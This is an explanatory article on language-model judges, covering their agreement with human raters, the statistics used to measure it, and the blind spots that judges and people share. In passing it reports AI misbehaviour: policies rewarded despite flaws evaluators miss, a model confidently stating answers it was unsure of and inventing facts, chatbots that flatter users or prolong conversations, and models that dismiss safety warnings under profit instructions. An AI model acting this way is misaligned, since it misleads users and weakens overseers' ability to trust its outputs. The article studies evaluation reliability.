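# Language-model judges: agreement with human raters and shared blind spots

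## How people and models judge AI outputs

A language-model judge, or model judge, is a language model that compares or scores the outputs of AI systems. A human rater is a person who does the same job, whether a crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user. Verdicts from either are called preference feedback. No simple program can check whether a chatbot has drafted a good letter or explained a tax rule well, so developers used to pay people to read the answers and say which was better. Developers used the verdicts to rank finished models and to train new ones. Language models now give many of these verdicts.

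The usual justification for using a model in place of human raters is that their judgments agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But if people and the model both overlook some kind of failure, their judgments still agree, and the failure goes undetected.

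### From one verdict to a trained model

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained on conversations, responds with a phrase about increasing the money supply, repeated three times. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, writes three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment.

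If a human rater compares these two answers and picks Vicuna's, a database gains one row, called a preference pair, containing the prompt, answer A, answer B, and the verdict "B". The simplest scheme records nothing else, including her reasons and any doubts she had about the winner.

One row teaches a model very little, so developers collect many thousands and fit a reward model to them. This is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, as a prediction of how raters would receive the answer. The common way to fit it turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

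P(raters prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model gives LLaMA's answer 0.5 and Vicuna's 1.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers Vicuna's is about 73%. The rater did prefer Vicuna's, so fitting adjusts the parameters to widen the gap. It would have narrowed the gap if she had chosen LLaMA's. Over thousands of comparisons, the parameters settle at the values that best match the raters' recorded choices.

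A reward model learns what a good answer is from human annotations, without being given a definition. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which applies the method to plans for undoing damage caused by a software agent, presents this as an advantage because nobody has to write down how people trade one quality against another. The model also learns to overlook what the raters failed to notice.

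The last step is training the policy, the model that writes the answers being judged. In one widely used method, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce the rest. This repeats over many prompts without anyone reading the answers. The raters' opinions reach the policy only through these scores, so a flaw that raters never marked down doesn't lower an answer's score.

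### A model in the rater's place

Zheng and colleagues gave the bond exchange to GPT-4. It preferred Vicuna's answer, which it described as relevant and accurate, to LLaMA's, which it criticised as repetitive and short of clear examples. This verdict would be recorded in the database in the same form as a human rater's, so the later steps that use it don't have to change. A developer can also skip the separate reward model and use the judge's verdicts directly as the reward in training.

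The bond example uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". A known weakness of pairwise comparison is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 45 per question when ranking 10 models to 190 when ranking 20.

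In single-answer scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two. In an experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge reads the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and returns a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to a reward between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

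Scoring answers separately and comparing them side by side can give different results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them together. A judge may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. So its opinion of an answer depends on how one asks for it.

In rubric scoring, an expert or another model writes a checklist of criteria for the particular prompt, and the judge answers yes or no to each. The criteria for the bond question might be that the answer gives three examples, that each concerns ordinary life, and that the answer gets the direction of interest rates right. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of criteria met, so two out of three earns 0.67. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge receives the whole list in one prompt and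 marks each item true or false with a one-sentence reason. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion and instructs the judge to ignore all other qualities of the answer, to keep its performance on some criteria from influencing the verdict on another.

A checklist misses errors that its criteria don't cover, though. If the criterion about interest rates is left out, an answer that has them backwards can still get full marks. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists poor coverage first among the faults it finds in generated rubrics, ahead of criteria that overlap or favor worse answers.

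#### What a verdict costs

Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and model judges are far cheaper. In one training run in *Autorubric* (2026), one of Google's smaller Gemini models judged answers from the model being trained, which went through roughly 320 prompts five times. The judging cost about $12 in total. Prompts had seven or eight expert-written criteria on average, so even with only one answer per prompt each time, the judge gave some 12,000 yes-or-no verdicts at about a tenth of a cent each.

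Training requires so many verdicts that running even a model judge becomes a burden. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation by using a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters. They read its verdicts with a probe (a small classifier on the model's internal activations) instead of having the model write them out. On science questions, a policy trained on this judge's rewards reached a rubric score of 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long. The economic pressure that led large models to replace human judges now evidently favours replacing large judges with small ones.

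#### How model verdicts entered training

Developers were already training models on model verdicts before the 2023 agreement study. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* described how a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model applied them. One stated motive was speed. When developers change their minds about what they want, human labels become outdated and someone must collect new ones, whereas a model judge only needs new instructions.

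The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own model's votes as feedback on open-ended questions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that still uses rules or test cases to grade the tasks they can check. For everything else, DeepSeek has replaced the reward model that returns only a number, which needs extensive human annotation, with a generative reward model that reasons in words before it scores and grades with the help of rubrics. The policy itself is the grader, so the same network writes and judges the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. The company reports that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and calls the scoring highly robust. That is DeepSeek's own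 assessment, and an obvious concern with this arrangement is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, above their merit.

Other laboratories mix the two sources. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's constitution, a document describing the values it wants the model to have, to rank possible responses, and that these rankings can then be used to train later versions. People still contribute judgments, since Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers. Neither document specifies how the work is divided between these workers and Claude.

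### Counting agreement

To test whether a model judge can stand in for a person, researchers give both the same items and measure their agreement rate, which is the share of items on which they give the same verdict. Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 pairs of answers, with no ties allowed. Both choose the first answer in 50 pairs and the second in 30. They disagree on the other 20, with each rater choosing the first answer in ten of them. Their agreement rate is 80%.

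Some of that is luck. Each of the two chose the first answer 60 times. Two raters who chose it 60% of the time without reading a word would both land on it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and both on the second answer in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree on 52% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa takes this out by asking how much of the remaining room the raters fill:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

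A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when one verdict is very common. If two raters each approved 90% of answers at random, they would be expected to agree on 82% of them.

Both measures compare one rater with another. Determining whether either rater is right requires a reference label, which is a verdict reached independently of the raters being tested, for example by running the code or looking up the source.

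### Slips and blind spots

Vicuna's winning answer about the bonds contains a mistake. According to the answer, the Federal Reserve's purchases increase demand for bonds, which may raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Higher demand normally raises bond prices, which lowers yields and makes borrowing cheaper. This is much of the reason central banks buy bonds in a slump. GPT-4 nonetheless described the answer as accurate. Its preference for Vicuna's answer is still defensible, because LLaMA's is close to useless.

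A human rater could let this pass for either of two reasons. She may know how bond prices work but have read too fast, and the next rater will probably catch a slip like that. Or she may not know how bond prices work, and then she will miss it every time, as will everyone else who doesn't know. The second case is a blind spot, a kind of failure that a rater systematically doesn't mark as a failure.

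Even careful raters can miss fabricated evidence. For example, a clear, sensible answer to a medical question might end by citing a nonexistent clinical trial, complete with authors, journal and year. A careful rater who finds nothing that conflicts with what she knows might prefer this answer to one that admits uncertainty and cites nothing. She would have to look the trial up to catch the fabrication, and she won't if she has three minutes per pair. A model judge without a search tool is not much better placed, since it can only compare the reference with what it retained from training. Stronger models still produce answers with unearned confidence. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model also made up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall.

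Adding raters reduces errors from slips but not from blind spots. If each rater independently misses a flaw 20% of the time, a majority of three misses it in about 10% of cases and a majority of nine in about 2%. If each misses it 95% of the time, because hardly anyone looks up references, a majority of three misses it more than 99% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single rater. Fitting a reward model to many verdicts works much like a vote. Slips raise some verdicts and lower others, so their effects largely cancel, but a blind spot shifts many verdicts in the same direction and becomes part of what the reward model predicts.

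### Three things that can happen to the undetected failures

Replacing or supplementing human raters with model judges changes which failures go undetected. Suppose a policy's outputs contain 100 serious failures and human raters miss 30 of them. If only 18 of those 30 are missed once model judges are used, and the other 70 are still caught, the undetected set shrinks.

The blind spot shifts if 30 flawed outputs still get through but not the same 30, for instance if the judges catch 15 that people missed and pass 15 that people would have caught. That is an improvement if the 15 they catch would have done more damage than the 15 they pass.

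The problem compounds if 45 failures get through. It also compounds if the same 30 get through but the developer becomes more confident that none do. For example, she might treat a high agreement rate as a second opinion and cut the audit budget. The same number of failures would be missed, but there would be less chance of anyone looking for them.

It is hard for a team to tell these outcomes apart. A team that tests only for the 30 failures it originally ran into will mistake a shift in its failures for a reduction, because nobody knows to test for the 15 new ones.

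## The finding that model judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other

The claim that model judges match people goes back to an experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench, with ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and gave every question a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the whole set. GPT-4 was the strongest, and LLaMA-13B, which lost in the bond example, was the weakest. The other four were GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B.

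The human raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. For each question, they saw two anonymous answers side by side. Their instructions were close to those in GPT-4's prompt, but also asked them to use the tie button sparingly. Raters could skip up to five questions if unsure, and could look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. They cast about 3,000 votes.

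Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that, on a randomly chosen question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a randomly chosen person who had judged it. The human baseline is the probability that two different people who had judged the question gave the same verdict.

### Where the 85% comes from

The results depend on what one does with ties. The numbers in brackets are the votes behind each percentage.

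| | First question, ties left out | First question, ties counted | Follow-up, ties left out | Follow-up, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% (859) | 66% (1,343) | 85% (864) | 66% (1,325) |
| Two people | 81% (479) | 63% (721) | 82% (474) | 67% (707) |
| Guessing at random | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

The claim of parity usually refers to figures that exclude ties, in which GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time and people agree with each other 81% of the time. When ties are counted, both rates fall to about two in three. GPT-4's rate is then three points higher than the rate between people on the first question and one point lower on the follow-up, so parity is still a fair description.

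GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted its choice as a vote if it was the same both times and recorded a tie if it changed with the order. The 85% agreement figure excludes ties, so it leaves out every comparison in which GPT-4's preference depended on the order of the answers, as well as those in which GPT-4 or the person saw no difference. On the first question, 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people are excluded for these reasons.

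Leaving out ties can make an unstable judge look as good as a stable one. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model with a strong position bias, matched GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on the first question when ties were left out. But fewer than half of its comparisons remained (648 of 1,341), and with ties counted its agreement was 54%, against GPT-4's 66%. Leaving out ties doesn't obviously favour GPT-4 over people, since it also removes about a third of the comparisons between two people.

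Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a judge that votes with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. To allow for this, the researchers also compared both people and GPT-4 with the majority vote on each question. On the first question, with ties left out, a person matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time. The person's own vote presumably counts towards that majority, which would raise the 90%. Still, GPT-4 is somewhat behind a typical rater by this measure, whereas the usual comparison puts it slightly ahead.

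A second set of data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitor 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. The researchers had no measure of how often people agreed with each other there, so the votes support the level of agreement on ordinary people's questions but can't show that it matches the level between people.

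### Easy pairs, hard pairs and changed minds

GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with people on roughly 70% of non-tied votes when the two models being compared won about equally often, and on nearly 100% when one model almost always won. It takes little skill to prefer GPT-4's answers to LLaMA-13B's, so the overall agreement rate partly reflects how many lopsided pairs the test contained. Agreement between people may well fall to 70% on the evenly matched pairs too, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that breakdown.

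When a judge scores several answers that a policy wrote to the same prompt during training, the answers will usually be closer in quality than Vicuna's and LLaMA's answers about bonds, because they all come from one model. The judge's agreement with people is therefore probably nearer the 70% end of the range.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers also showed the rater GPT-4's verdict and explanation. The rater could then call the verdict wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and change their vote. Raters found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

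One of these cases involved headlines for an article on bio-energy. The question asked for headlines that handled the ethical dilemmas with care, and GPT-4 objected that one set didn't mention them. A rater who had overlooked that part of the question would have good reason to switch. Zheng and colleagues took results like this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better, and sometimes it surely can. But a rater might also give way to a fluent explanation that is wrong. The researchers didn't show raters contrary verdicts from other people, or deliberately mistaken ones, so the study can't show how much of the 34% was correction rather than persuasion.

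"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also acknowledges that it concentrates on helpfulness, largely neglects safety, and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. Two raters can agree that an answer is better even if one prefers it for its facts and the other for its layout.

### Raters that vary too little

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on training from preference feedback, used model judges to supply the preference pairs so that researchers could develop training methods without paying people for every experiment. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), the university centre that announced the project, this cost 45 times less than crowd workers. Methods that performed better with simulated feedback also tended to perform better with human feedback.

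The simulated raters agreed closely with people and shared their preferences for longer outputs and lists. But GPT-4 working from one prompt gave much more consistent verdicts than a group of people would. To reproduce the disagreement among people, the designers needed to write 13 different prompts, spread them over several models and add random noise to the labels. Even then, the settings that worked best for training on simulated feedback differed from those that worked best for human feedback.

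An average agreement rate can't show whether a judge reproduces the spread of human opinion, because a judge may match the typical person very well without doing so. The spread is partly noise, but some of it comes from people knowing different things. If one crowd worker in ten understands bond prices, a crowd will sometimes mark down Vicuna's answer for its error. A single judge that misses the error once will probably miss it every time. The evidence that the simulator resembles people is also narrow, since *AlpacaFarm* validated it with 13 crowd workers and warns that they may not represent people more broadly.

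### With a reference answer and without one

Model judges have improved since 2023, but whether they now match people depends mostly on the task. The evidence that they do is strongest when raters have a reference answer or check for one clearly described feature. The results are worse when raters have to decide how good something is, or how much of something is too much.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the newer tests. It used 1,994 answers from question-answering systems, on material that ranged from encyclopedia passages to company filings. Three professionals compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. Then 54 models scored the same answers in the same way. The professionals had already passed a trial of 350 tasks, and their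 agreement was high, with an average kappa of 0.801.

Han and colleagues first required each model to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models did. A correlation can be high even if a judge is consistently too harsh, so they then computed each judge's kappa with the individual raters. Twenty-three judges fell within the normal range of human variation, and another four agreed with people more closely than that. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, had the highest kappa, at 0.813. Han and colleagues leave open whether the four are more reliable than people or apply the rules too simply. Their human range is also fairly generous, since it includes a judge with a kappa of 0.765.

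Half of the judges agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, on a task that suits model judges well. Human and model raters only had to decide whether two texts said the same thing, without needing to know whether the reference was right.

Small judges without a reference answer can do far worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a tiny GPT-2 model answer 100 questions three times each, and nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two locally run judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same answers with a written rubric. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, but LLaMA's scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and Qwen's at 0.340. Both judges scored the answers too high, LLaMA by 23 points and Qwen by about 10.

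The judges' agreement with people varied widely by kind of question. On factual questions the correlations were 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen, but on reasoning and writing neither judge exceeded 0.16. On mathematics Qwen reached 0.51, while LLaMA was close to zero. Each judge scored every answer three times, and on more than 90% of the answers all three scores were identical. Most of their disagreement with people therefore can't be random error, and asking the same judge again wouldn't remove it.

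A comparison with *Judge's Verdict* suggests how much a reference answer helps. In that paper, Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model of the same size as Tiwari's LLaMA, correlated with the human average at 0.80. The two studies also used different answers and raters, so the reference answer can't explain the whole gap, but it is the most likely reason the gap is so wide.

Tiwari's study covers only two judges from 2024 and the output of one very weak model. Agreement among the nine people is also extraordinarily high for independent raters on a 100-point scale, and Tiwari doesn't explain who they were. The result is still relevant now that stronger judges exist, because developers can also train models on the verdicts of small judges, as Xie and colleagues did.

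### Checking for a particular behaviour

Model judges also do well on yes-or-no questions about one feature of an answer, at least for some features. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users, claiming to have a human life or using tricks to prolong the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether a response breaks a given rule. To validate the judge, six people worked in pairs, so that two of them labelled each of 90 responses. Claude agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other.

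They then ran a second study with 20 new responses for each of nine rules, and the gap was slightly wider. The table shows agreement for five of the rules and for all nine together.

| Does the response... | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invent personal details? | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| express emotions of its own? | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
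| defer to the user when it shouldn't? | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| flatter the user? | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| try to prolong the conversation? | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Claude does slightly better than a second person at spotting an invented biography, where a rater can point to the sentence that contains it. Flattery is harder for the model judges because they have to decide whether the praise exceeds what the user's message deserves. People found this fairly easy and agreed with each other on 90% of the responses, but none of the three models agreed with people on more than 70%.

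The judges agree with each other about flattery. Huang and colleagues had all three score the same set of nearly 90,000 cases across the nine rules. On flattery, the kappas ran from 0.68 to 0.82 between judges and from 0.33 to 0.44 between a judge and a person. The two ranges come from different samples and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the three companies' models share a standard for acceptable praise that differs from people's. A developer who checked one judge against another would find reassuring agreement on the rule where people would disagree with the judges most.

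By contrast, the judges differ from one another on attempts to prolong the conversation. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of responses and Claude 49%. Some of Claude's advantage over the other two may come from the researchers revising the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. The samples are also small, with 20 responses per rule, so a single response moves the human figure by five points. A few changed labels would not close the 20-point gap on flattery, but Claude's lead over people on invented details amounts to one verdict in 40.

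Disagreement over individual responses may not matter much for some purposes, such as ranking models. Any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on only 74% to 86% of responses, but their rankings of the tested models had a correlation of at least 0.96. Averaging over thousands of verdicts gives a good ranking as long as a judge's errors affect all the models in roughly the same way.

A smaller audit also found that model judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether telling eight models to maximise profit made them more inclined to dismiss an ambiguous safety warning in company documents. A jury of three models, one of which was also among the eight, decided by majority whether each response was permissive. Two people then coded 100 of the responses. On whether a response was permissive, the jury's kappa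 was 0.71 with one person and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.68 between the two people.

The 0.68 comes from a single pair of people, and a third annotator could easily have moved it up or down. When all three of So's categories (conservative, neutral and permissive) were used, the jury matched one person on 90% of the responses and the other on 76%. One of the two had expertise in safety and compliance, but So doesn't say which. If the jury agreed more with the expert, its verdicts look better than the kappas suggest. If it agreed more with the other person, the expert may have noticed things that the jury and the layperson both missed.

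### Grading expert work

The clearest claim against this finding comes from law. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. The court applies a four-step test in such cases, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's freedom of expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

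Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the court's reasoning and scored how thoroughly it handled each step, from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the analyses by the same criteria. Raina and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and ordered scores. For thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among the students. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. They conclude that the model judges share a pattern with each other rather than with people, and that they can't replace human graders.

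An alpha of 0.09 would normally mean that the students were close to guessing. Raina and colleagues argue that it doesn't here, because the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s, so alpha's correction for chance removes most of that agreement. This is a reasonable defence of the students, but it weakens the case against the judges, because if the students' scores barely separate one analysis from another, their average is a poor benchmark. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three has a reliability of roughly 0.23, and even a judge that scored the true quality of every analysis perfectly would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is less weak when compared with that maximum.

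The judges were also not always more consistent than the students. Alpha for whether an analysis was concise was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. Claude graded about half a point lower than the students, and DeepSeek almost half a point higher. But the judges and students ranked the three prompts in the same order, with a prompt written by a legal expert first. Every judge also matched the students at least 96% of the time on whether each step of the test was present, though such agreement is easy to reach when the answer is nearly always yes.

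The students saw the most serious shortcomings in the fourth step of the analyses under all three prompts, but the model judges gave their lowest marks to the third step under two of them. In one case, the court accepted a restriction on printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey, partly because prison staff couldn't reasonably check large quantities of photocopies for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analyses missed this practical point and scored 2 out of 5 on the fourth step. Raina and colleagues warn that model judges tend to overrate this step, which is the hardest of the four and depends most on knowing how a prison works.

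## What an agreement rate can and cannot show

GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. As Zheng and colleagues noted, a judge can get this result just by voting with the majority more often than people do, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 judges better than a person.

### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

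Suppose that every pair of answers has a typical verdict, the one that most people would give. Each person gives it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both give the typical verdict or both give the other one:

P(two people agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.81 gives p ≈ 0.89. A judge that always gave the typical verdict would therefore agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time, eight points more than two people agree with each other. The rate is higher because only the person might give an atypical verdict, whereas either of two people might.

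If a judge gives the typical verdict with probability q and a person gives it with probability p, they agree with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). For 85% agreement, GPT-4 would have to give the typical verdict about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a person. This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is better. GPT-4 could have reached 94% by reading more carefully than people, or by having the same habits and applying them more consistently.

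The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that raters judge independently and that all pairs are equally hard. It still works if some raters are more typical than others, because p is then an average over raters. Differences in difficulty matter more. Suppose raters are unanimous on 62% of pairs and split evenly on the other 38%. Two raters still agree 81% of the time (62% plus half of 38%), but no judge can score above 81%, because any verdict on an evenly split pair matches only half the raters. The highest possible score for a judge is between 81% and 89%, depending on how difficulty varies.

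The pairs in the GPT-4 experiment clearly varied in how easy they were to judge, because GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. This variation would make GPT-4 an even closer match to the typical person. For example, if people split evenly on 21% of pairs and gave the typical verdict 94% of the time on the rest, two people would agree 81% of the time and the best possible score would be 85%. To score 85%, GPT-4 would have had to give the typical verdict on every pair that had one.

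If three people voted on each pair and all pairs were equally difficult, GPT-4 should match the majority vote about 92% of the time, but Zheng and colleagues measured 85%. Having too few voters per pair may explain the gap. Six models and 80 opening questions make 1,200 possible comparisons, and people cast only about 1,340 votes on them, so many of the "majorities" must have been one or two people.

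### Catching a flaw that people miss

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of answers contain a hidden flaw, such as a fabricated citation, that leads people to prefer the worse answer. On the other 900, the typical human verdict is correct. A judge that follows people's preferences in both groups, as GPT-4 does in the equal-difficulty model, agrees with a person 85% of the time.

Now suppose the judge gets a search tool and picks the better answer in all 100 flawed pairs, while its other verdicts stay the same. On the flawed pairs, it agrees only with the 11% of people who also chose the better answer. Its overall agreement falls to 78%, below the rate at which two people agree.

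| | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 815 | 81% |
| A judge that follows people everywhere | 856 | 85% |
| The same judge, but catching all 100 flaws | 950 | 78% |
| The same judge, missing the flaws and making 94 extra mistakes elsewhere | 761 | 78% |

The last two judges have the same agreement rate, although one is right on 189 more pairs. A developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement rate would get the one that follows people throughout and misses almost every flaw. A judge would be no more accurate than people if it were right on only 56 of the 100 flawed pairs.

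The penalty for catching a flaw depends on how many people the flaw fools. If it fools only half of them, catching it doesn't lower the judge's agreement rate, since either verdict would match half the people. The penalty is largest when the flaw fools nearly everyone, which is also when a second opinion would be most valuable.

### Where people are unanimous

Disagreement among people can also hide a judge's mistakes. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the people's. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

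| | Share of pairs | Between people | Between Claude and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Claude's alpha was higher than a person's on pairs where people disagreed and lower on pairs where everyone agreed. Combining the two groups makes Claude look as reliable as a person. It gave a different label from all five people on 11% of the unanimous pairs, and on 20% of those in SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind.

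The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 on unanimous pairs makes Claude look worse than it is. People agree perfectly on these pairs only because the researchers selected them for unanimity, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with the other five. On the disputed pairs, the comparison unfairly favours Claude. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but any third verdict has to match one of them, even if it is a coin toss. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed with simulated data that a random labeller can appear to do as well as people when enough items are disputed.

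They also split up some of the votes from the original GPT-4 experiment. In three pairings of models, at least three people had voted on each of 51 comparisons and all agreed. GPT-4 gave the same verdict as the people on 40 of them. The sample is small, but GPT-4 disagreed with all the voters on about one in five of the comparisons that people found clearest.

The votes don't show who was right about the other 11. GPT-4 may have made a mistake that any person would have avoided, or noticed something that all the voters missed. On MNLI, Claude's 20 labels for the unanimous pairs had an alpha of 0.97 with one another, so Claude disagreed with people consistently, as Tiwari's small judges did. Elangovan and colleagues point out that measures such as alpha were not designed to detect errors that repeat.

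### When judges agree with one another

Some developers check a judge against other judges instead of people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether this is safe, using 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer for language, hallucinations (invented content) and task quality (whether it met requirements that a rater could check). The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

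| | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge-person as a share of person-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for flattery. The gap was much smaller on task quality, which fits the earlier evidence that judges do best when there is something definite to check.

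Mukherjee and colleagues describe the result geometrically. They treat each rater's scores as an arrow with one coordinate per answer, so the arrows of raters who score alike point in similar directions. If each rater's average is first subtracted from their scores, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the raters. For a single rubric, the angles contain the same information as the correlations, but they make it easy to picture people and judges as two groups pointing in different directions.

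The researchers conclude that judges share a standard that people give little weight. That is plausible for language, where native speakers may notice awkward phrasing that a model accepts. It is less clear for hallucinations, which the researchers class as subjective. Whether an answer contains invented content is mostly a factual question, and the correlation of 0.364 between people's ratings suggests that they often couldn't tell. The judges may have missed inventions that people caught, or caught some that people missed. The study has no independent check of the facts, so its correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

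#### Averages make the target easier

Correlations also depend on whether researchers compare a judge with one person or with the average of several. On task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.418 with a single person and 0.519 with the average of all three people. The correlation between two people was 0.474, so the judges would seem to do better than people in the second comparison, even though their scores are the same in both.

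The increase is what one would expect from averaging. If k people's scores correlate with one another at ρ and vary by the same amount, comparing a judge with their average multiplies its correlation by

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With three people and ρ = 0.474, this factor is 1.24, and 0.418 × 1.24 = 0.519. The correlation rises because averaging cancels some of the people's individual quirks, and it rises more when people disagree more. At ρ = 0.8, roughly the level among the professionals in *Judge's Verdict*, averaging three people raises a judge's correlation by only 7%. At the 0.36 that Mukherjee and colleagues found for language, it raises it by 32%.

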